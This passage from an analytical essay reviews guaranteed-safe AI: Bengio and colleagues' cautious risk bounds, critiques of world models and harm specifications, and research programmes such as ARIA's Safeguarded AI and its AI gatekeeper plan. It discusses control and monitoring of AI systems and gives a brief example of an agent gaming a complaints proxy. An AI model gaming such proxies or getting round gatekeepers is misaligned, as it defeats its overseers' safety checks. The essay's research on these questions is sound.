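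For 80% confidence, δ is 0.2 and α has to be below 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With α = 0.04, the program keeps the backup theory only if its posterior is at least 4%, which it isn't, so the program drops it. The threshold for the report theory is 3.9% and its posterior is 8%, so it stays, and the bound on harm is 30%. The average over all four theories is 4.5%. With a limit of 5%, an agent that used the average would delete the files, while one that used the bound would not.

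A higher confidence level makes the bound more conservative. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0125. With α = 0.012, the threshold for the backup theory is only 1.2%, so the theory stays and the bound rises to 90%.

The proof uses the same type of argument as the certificates for continuous systems. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never increases on average as data arrive. Here it starts at 1/0.25 = 4, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 4/20, or 20%. With at least 80% confidence, the true theory's posterior therefore always stays above 5%, and the agent can ignore a theory that has fallen to 2%.

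The result holds even when the agent sees only part of the state and the data aren't independent samples. A simpler version, for independent samples from a fixed distribution, uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. With enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

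Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. The developer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below one in 20 million, so the program has to keep almost every theory that the data haven't practically ruled out. An operator who doubts that the priors have a sound basis has reason to doubt the confidence level too.

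Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game. In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options, whose average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 theories. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. With a small α, the check rejected almost every action, and the agent survived but earned little reward. With a medium α, the agent did about as well as it did under a check based on the average. All theories started with the same prior, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this game once α reaches 1/1,024. The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but with a large α it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

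The limit in this game applies to each action separately. If the agent accepts a 10% risk on each action, its chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%. This check would therefore also need something like a violation budget.

For a realistic agent, developers would have to use neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find the most alarming theory, and errors in those networks could make the bound wrong. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to limit excessive caution.

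### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the physical and social world is too complicated and too poorly understood for a trustworthy model. For example, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had proposed machines that provably make only safe DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

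Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This answers the objection by leaving the biology to the board. Hatfield-Dodds's point about microbiology still applies to the more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where an AI uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit.

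Ammann replies more generally that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Interval MDPs work on the same principle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of things a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them.

It is hard to make the set large enough to be right but small enough to be useful. If the set allows the recipient of an email to do anything, then in the worst case any email could lead to violence, and a cautious verifier would never let the agent send one. Ruling out such reactions takes knowledge of psychology that nobody can prove. One critic commenting on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this type are feasible. That seems too harsh for machines in controlled surroundings, since engineers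 already compute such bounds for them, but I know of no example that refutes it for an agent that talks to people all day.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This may be true, but an AI could predict the world without giving people a model they can inspect. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys models that AI systems use to predict the results of their actions and warns that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. Errors can also come from what the system observes and remembers, or from how it evaluates and carries out its plans.

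*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. Existing methods can measure how much some learned abstractions differ from the original system. The proposal is still a research plan, but if it worked for general-purpose agents, it would provide much of what the camera-based methods for robots lack.

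### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to define which outcomes are unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this is hard for a requirement such as "never give harmful advice". Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The formula can replace harm with a proxy that is easier to measure, but the proxy may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. For example, a customer service agent that has to keep complaints low could make it difficult to complain.

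Their most convincing reply is that many valuable tasks don't need a definition of harm. For example, an AI that translates a program into another language can prove that the new program behaves like the old one. For concepts that resist definition, a formula could rely on a neural network to recognise them, but then the guarantee again depends on a model being right. They also point out, fairly, that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, but this doesn't supply the missing definition.

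Bengio and colleagues would treat different interpretations of "harm" as different theories and follow the most cautious plausible one. This avoids committing to a single definition too early, though the right interpretation must still be among those considered. Data may not show which interpretation is right, because "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well as long as the records are correct. A small α keeps both interpretations under consideration but makes the agent more cautious.

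The critic who commented on Ammann's post complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the method is feasible, and powerful general AI when arguing that it is important. I think the examples so far do less to answer this objection than any other. A verified program translator is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a specification for an agent that might be asked to do anything.

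### Proofs about models and risks in reality

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a safety proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then convince others that the model matches reality instead of convincing them directly that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time asking what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The value of ε can't come from the proof, so somebody has to justify it with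 evidence about the real world.

Monitoring a system while it runs seems useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring is a way to check that. The critic quoted earlier objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A more serious worry is that the first sign of an error in the model may be the accident itself.

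A further objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro agrees that directly verifying such networks is unlikely to be practical, and proposes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world instead. The AI would have to submit a proof that its output meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would only have to check the proof, which takes little computation. Finding proofs used to require scarce experts, but the AI-generated results on stochastic games and linear programming in 2026 suggest that the shortage of experts is becoming much less of an obstacle.

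Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricting AI to a tool that only answers formal questions would be stable. Anyone could repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and have a robot carry it out. Software written to be verifiable may also perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which would give competitors a reason to avoid it. Omohundro would address this by putting the gatekeepers in infrastructure, such as DNA synthesis machines, so that they check requests from any AI. This protects only equipment whose owners install a gatekeeper.

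## Judging what the research programmes have delivered

Several publicly funded research programmes aim to take these methods from small examples to systems people rely on. Each programme should be judged by its own aims and by whether its results are scalable, expressive and robust at the same time. A method that handles camera images by giving up its guarantee, or keeps its guarantee only for a few thousand states, leaves most of the problem unsolved.

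### DEUCE

The computer scientist Nils Jansen leads DEUCE, short for Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty. VERSEN's *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022) announced the project's grant of €1.5 million from the European Research Council (ERC), and work began in January 2023. The announcement named scalability, expressiveness and robustness as the challenges. The project's entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS's *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning*, lists three slightly different ones:

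1. Complex environments lead to very large state spaces.
2. Most approaches assume discrete states, but real problems are often continuous.
3. Knowledge of the environment is uncertain, and guarantees have to hold anyway.

The first two are mainly about scale and the third is about robustness. "Expressiveness" in DEUCE chiefly means that models can capture several kinds of uncertainty, so none of the three is about richer requirements. For example, a drone model with random wind and an unknown mass is more expressive than one with random wind alone, even if the only requirement is to reach a target without crashing. It would therefore be unfair to fault DEUCE for doing little with temporal logic, but the project is unlikely to help people who need complicated requirements.

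CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty* reports the project's results up to June 2025. For large state spaces, it highlights safe learning from camera images and a method for systems with many agents that each have only partial information. The project had planned to use learned abstractions that keep the parts of a system relevant to its correctness. The camera method has no proof that its learned description keeps those parts, so the challenge of large state spaces is the furthest from being met.

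The work on continuous spaces comes closest to the plan. The interval abstractions behind the satellite and drone tests come with proofs relating them to the original systems, and some allow for model uncertainty as well as noise, but they still work only in a few dimensions. CORDIS also lists the shield for agents that lack full information as progress on continuous spaces, although the shield was tested on small grids with discrete states.

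On uncertain knowledge, the report highlights a game-based definition of robust POMDPs, methods for deciding when a measurement is worth making, and safe learning from limited data when the agent can't see the full state. The definition may turn out to be the most useful, because it lets researchers state exactly which guarantee they have proved.

CORDIS lists 22 publications from 2023 and 2024. Some cover practical questions missing from the highlights, such as how strongly a worst-case result depends on each unknown parameter. Knowing this helps an engineer decide what to measure next. Temporal logic appears in none of the 22 titles.

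Jansen's 2026 paper with Galesloot and Rhemrev, on shields for learning from a fixed record, continued this work, whether or not DEUCE funded it. It made progress on scale and robustness together, but its tests were still discrete simulations. DEUCE's stated goal was to bring verification closer to real-world use, but the report to mid-2025 describes no trial on a physical machine. DEUCE has done well as basic research, especially for a grant of its size, but engineers still have to find out how much of it works outside a simulator.

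### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, roughly 40 times DEUCE's grant. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the original plan applied that paper's ideas.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposed building an AI "gatekeeper" that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. Setting one up would involve three jobs:

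1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with the safety requirements. People audit both.
2. AI models search for a proof that the probability of breaking a requirement stays below a limit. A much simpler program checks the proof.
3. Further training turns a powerful AI model into a controller that such proofs can cover. A backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over if verification fails during use.

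Where an exact proof was too difficult, the plan allowed some kinds of statistical evidence. The checker would confirm that the random numbers behind the evidence came from a verifiable public source. This would presumably stop a developer from repeating a test until it gave a good result.

Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three strands to refute a common objection. The tooling strand was meant to show that people can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning strand was meant to show that verified systems can compete economically, by training a controller that beat uncertified ones in simulation. The applications strand was meant to show that people would use such systems, by getting an organisation to run one in production.

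Dalrymple wanted a demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid. The AI would have to improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations. The machine-learning strand aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9 on the scale from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. That paper does not count level 7 as a strong guarantee, so even the original plan allowed something weaker than a proved limit.

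There was also a political aim. Dalrymple argued that countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if the necessary research took less than 15 years and those systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn in the meantime. Cooperation would then be each side's best choice as long as the others cooperated too.

In Dalrymple's simplified model, people currently expect the research to take 30 years and yield 3% of the value. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. All four numbers are assumptions, and the second pair only just meets the two conditions, so the argument could fail even if the technical work succeeded.

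### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. It had planned to give a single organisation £18 million to run the strand, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that November, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the selection. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's money. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

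ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains. The applications strand was meant to show AI companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said this plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had turned out to be false. It decided that protecting computer systems was now more urgent.

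Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann gives two reasons for the overall change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Show that gatekeepers make powerful AI safe to use | Make formal modelling and verification much faster and more widely applicable |
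| Role of AI | Specially trained models write the proofs and become the controllers | Large numbers of general AI agents write models, software and proofs |
| Use of the £18 million | One organisation for machine learning | More work on tooling |
| First application | Physical operations, such as power grids | Cybersecurity |
| Wider hope | International agreement to use gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack |

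The first reason has held up well. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a separate organisation, five months after Ammann's thesis. The results are strong evidence that AI can make software verification practical on a larger scale, and that ARIA was right not to spend £18 million on developing similar abilities.

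The second reason is a judgement about politics. It may well be correct, but it doesn't show that gatekeepers fail. Cancelling the machine-learning strand and the second round of physical applications means the programme will probably not test two of the three objections it set out to refute: that verified controllers can't compete, and that nobody would use them.

The new plan still depends on the AI models, because they help people write the requirements and a proof checker can't detect a wrong requirement. Ammann accepts that the benefit depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and lists as an open question whether developers can assume the models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

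### The move to cybersecurity

ARIA (2026) argues in its call for proposals that a mathematical proof can rule out entire classes of attack. The American programme HACMS had already shown this was possible in principle. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. But the effort needed for such proofs used to grow quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI will change this.

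According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency offered teams £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified software, and offered another team £2–3 million to attack the results. It has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million in total. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In its continuing call, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and to state the threats and assumptions their proofs cover. The attacking team then tests each system, which should help reveal assumptions that don't hold.

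This cybersecurity work could do a lot of good, but it avoids much of the difficulty of uncertain environments. A program's code is available in full, so a team can reason about it directly instead of estimating its behaviour from samples. The main unknowns are what an attacker can do and whether the hardware behaves as expected. A power grid also depends on the weather, ageing equipment and millions of customers. Even complete success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can prove a useful limit on the probability of a blackout.

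Ammann intends to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, but has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. Since the programme ends that year, a new team would have little time to build, verify and test a controller for a real grid.

### One language for probabilities and ignorance

The theory part of the tooling strand still centres on uncertain environments. Engineers already have many modelling languages, including differential equations for physical motion and Markov processes for chance events. A model of a power grid may need several of them at once. Ammann plans to create a common foundation in which people and AI agents can express these languages and combine models written in them.

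The foundation has to allow both Bayesian uncertainty, where someone can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can. Suppose a grid operator wants to know the probability of a power shortage tomorrow. The forecast gives a 30% chance of still air, which would stop the wind turbines. Nobody can assign probabilities to how many people will charge their cars. Depending on that number, the risk of a shortage is 2–8% if the air is still and 0.5–1% if it is windy.

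| How the operator treats the unknowns | Probability of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Uses the middle of each range as if it were exact | About 2.0% |
| Uses the forecast, but keeps the ranges for car charging | 0.95% to 3.1% |
| Ignores the forecast and considers every possibility | 0.5% to 8% |

Under the first approach, the plan would pass a 3% limit, although the operator has no basis for choosing the middle of each range. The third discards a useful forecast. The second uses only the probabilities the operator has, and shows that the plan narrowly fails in the worst case.

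An interval MDP already combines chance with ignorance in this way, but ARIA wants a language that does so across very different kinds of models, which is much harder. The language has to represent which unknowns depend on each other. For example, if the charging habits that cause the most trouble on still days are harmless on windy ones, the 8% and the 1% can't both apply, and the true worst case is below 3.1%. The language also has to represent whether an unknown quantity is fixed in advance or can change in response to what the agent does.

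The foundation should also cover systems whose states are continuous or even infinite-dimensional. Ammann wants to require only that the set of states be σ-compact, which means that a sequence of compact sets can cover it. On the number line, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. The whole line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2, and so on together cover it.

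ARIA is relying on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them and how those relations combine. Circuit diagrams, Petri nets and many other engineering models can be described in these terms, so it may be possible to connect them under common rules. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this idea to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for the database language SQL. That is a high standard for a programme with about a year left, and a single framework may be too general to compute with efficiently.

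The toolkit's software has a more conventional goal. Innovate UK Business Connect lists £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the platform and the interfaces people will use to check the work. Many AI agents would search for proofs in parallel, each with its own copy of the data. The shared store would accept a theorem only if its proof passed the checker. If two agents' changes conflicted, the software would identify the constraint they had broken instead of just showing the differing text.

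An outsider, such as a regulator, who receives a proof from a company has to know that it applies to the system in use, but the company may not want to reveal how that system works. Ammann lists this practical problem as a subject for research.

### What the funded teams have produced

Most of the visible output so far is theory and preparation. ARIA chose 22 projects to develop the modelling foundation, and intended them to produce a single "dissertation-length" definition of the languages. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described that definition as forthcoming. At least seven of the projects had closed by then, including one on the core representation for the whole programme. They may have closed because their contracts ended, so the closures aren't evidence that they failed.

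Two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published the assume-guarantee rule for Lyapunov functions, which is purely theoretical so far. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads another ARIA project, on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, which that rule doesn't yet cover.

The original applications strand began with nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They can finish the first phase of their work, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. ARIA highlights SAILS, a team that studies pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems.

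This is useful groundwork, and the interviews may keep the team from working on a problem nobody has. However, building mathematical models of a supply chain is only the first of the three jobs in the gatekeeper plan. In its account of SAILS, ARIA doesn't mention a controller with a proved limit on the probability of harm.

Judged by the 2024 thesis, Safeguarded AI has not delivered its central demonstration, and much of the work meant to lead to it has been cancelled. It is too early to judge the programme by the 2026 thesis. The eight cybersecurity projects should provide a clear test, which they will pass if their proofs cover software that people use and the attackers fail to break it.

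### Other programmes

FUN2MODEL, an ERC project in Oxford, set out to provide guarantees for agents that use machine learning and interact with each other or with people. CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents* describes the project's aims, which include fairness and a framework for analysing multi-agent systems. CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* reports results up to March 2024.

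Perhaps its most useful product for engineers is an extended version of PRISM-games, a model checker for systems where several agents act at the same time. The software can find equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. If there are several, it can choose the one with the highest total benefit or one that treats the agents more equally. Equilibria are useful when, for example, two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement, because each robot makes its own choices and neither aims for the worst outcome for the other. The researchers also extended the underlying models to agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks.

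In FUN2MODEL, "robustness" often means robustness to small changes in a neural network's input. For example, a network that recognises traffic signs should give the same answer if someone slightly alters the image. This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't help if a self-driving car's model has the wrong probability of a child running into the road. Some of the project's other work comes closer to model uncertainty, such as bounds for networks whose weights are uncertain. The project also planned a framework for building guarantees from separate parts, but none of the six themes in its 2024 report is specifically about that.

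The aims of Auto-CyPheR, a project on robust synthesis for stochastic cyber-physical systems, come closest to meeting all three demands. CORDIS's *Improving reliability and safety of cyber-physical systems* describes a method that would automatically compute control software from high-level requirements. It would break large systems into parts and allow for errors in the model. If it worked, engineers could avoid much of the expensive testing that follows controller design.

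CORDIS's *Automated Synthesis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* lists 36 publications, some from as late as 2026. Seven have "temporal logic" in their titles, while none of DEUCE's do. Title counts are a crude measure, but these fit the difference in the projects' aims. The list includes SySCoRe 2.0 (a set of tools for continuous systems with temporal logic requirements) and work on networks of uncertain systems, power-grid frequency and aircraft collision avoidance. These cover all the parts of the plan, but an engineer still needs a single tool that combines them for a large system.

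In the US, the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme supports separate research projects instead of one shared toolkit. One failed idea therefore doesn't hold up the others, but the programme is harder to judge as a whole. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop had no common definition of safety, and without one it is difficult to compare the projects' results or combine their guarantees.

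The outputs of all these programmes overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the progress. CORDIS lists the paper with the satellite test as an output of both FUN2MODEL and DEUCE. One of its authors, Alessandro Abate, also leads an ARIA project and has co-written several papers on Auto-CyPheR's list. The overlap probably helps the research, because methods spread quickly between groups, but it also means that the five programmes are not independent attempts at the problem.

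| Programme | Aim | Demands addressed together | Largest demonstration | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEUCE | Verification that works with reinforcement learning | Scale and robustness, mostly for simple requirements | Simulated satellite docking in six dimensions, with a proved bound | Proofs for camera images, rich temporal requirements, physical trials |
| Safeguarded AI | First an AI gatekeeper, now tools for AI-written models and proofs | All three in the plan, but not yet in a working system | Models of pharmaceutical supply chains, without a verified controller | A guarantee for a physical system in use |
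| FUN2MODEL | Guarantees for learning agents that interact | Rich objectives and several agents, with some hidden information | The same satellite test, along with the PRISM-games software | Errors in the model of the environment, guarantees built from parts |
| Auto-CyPheR | Control software computed directly from requirements | Temporal logic and model uncertainty, with some work on networks | Studies of power-grid frequency and aircraft collision avoidance | One push-button tool for a large system |
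| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safety for systems with learned components | Depends on the project | No shared demonstration | A common definition of safety and a way to combine results |
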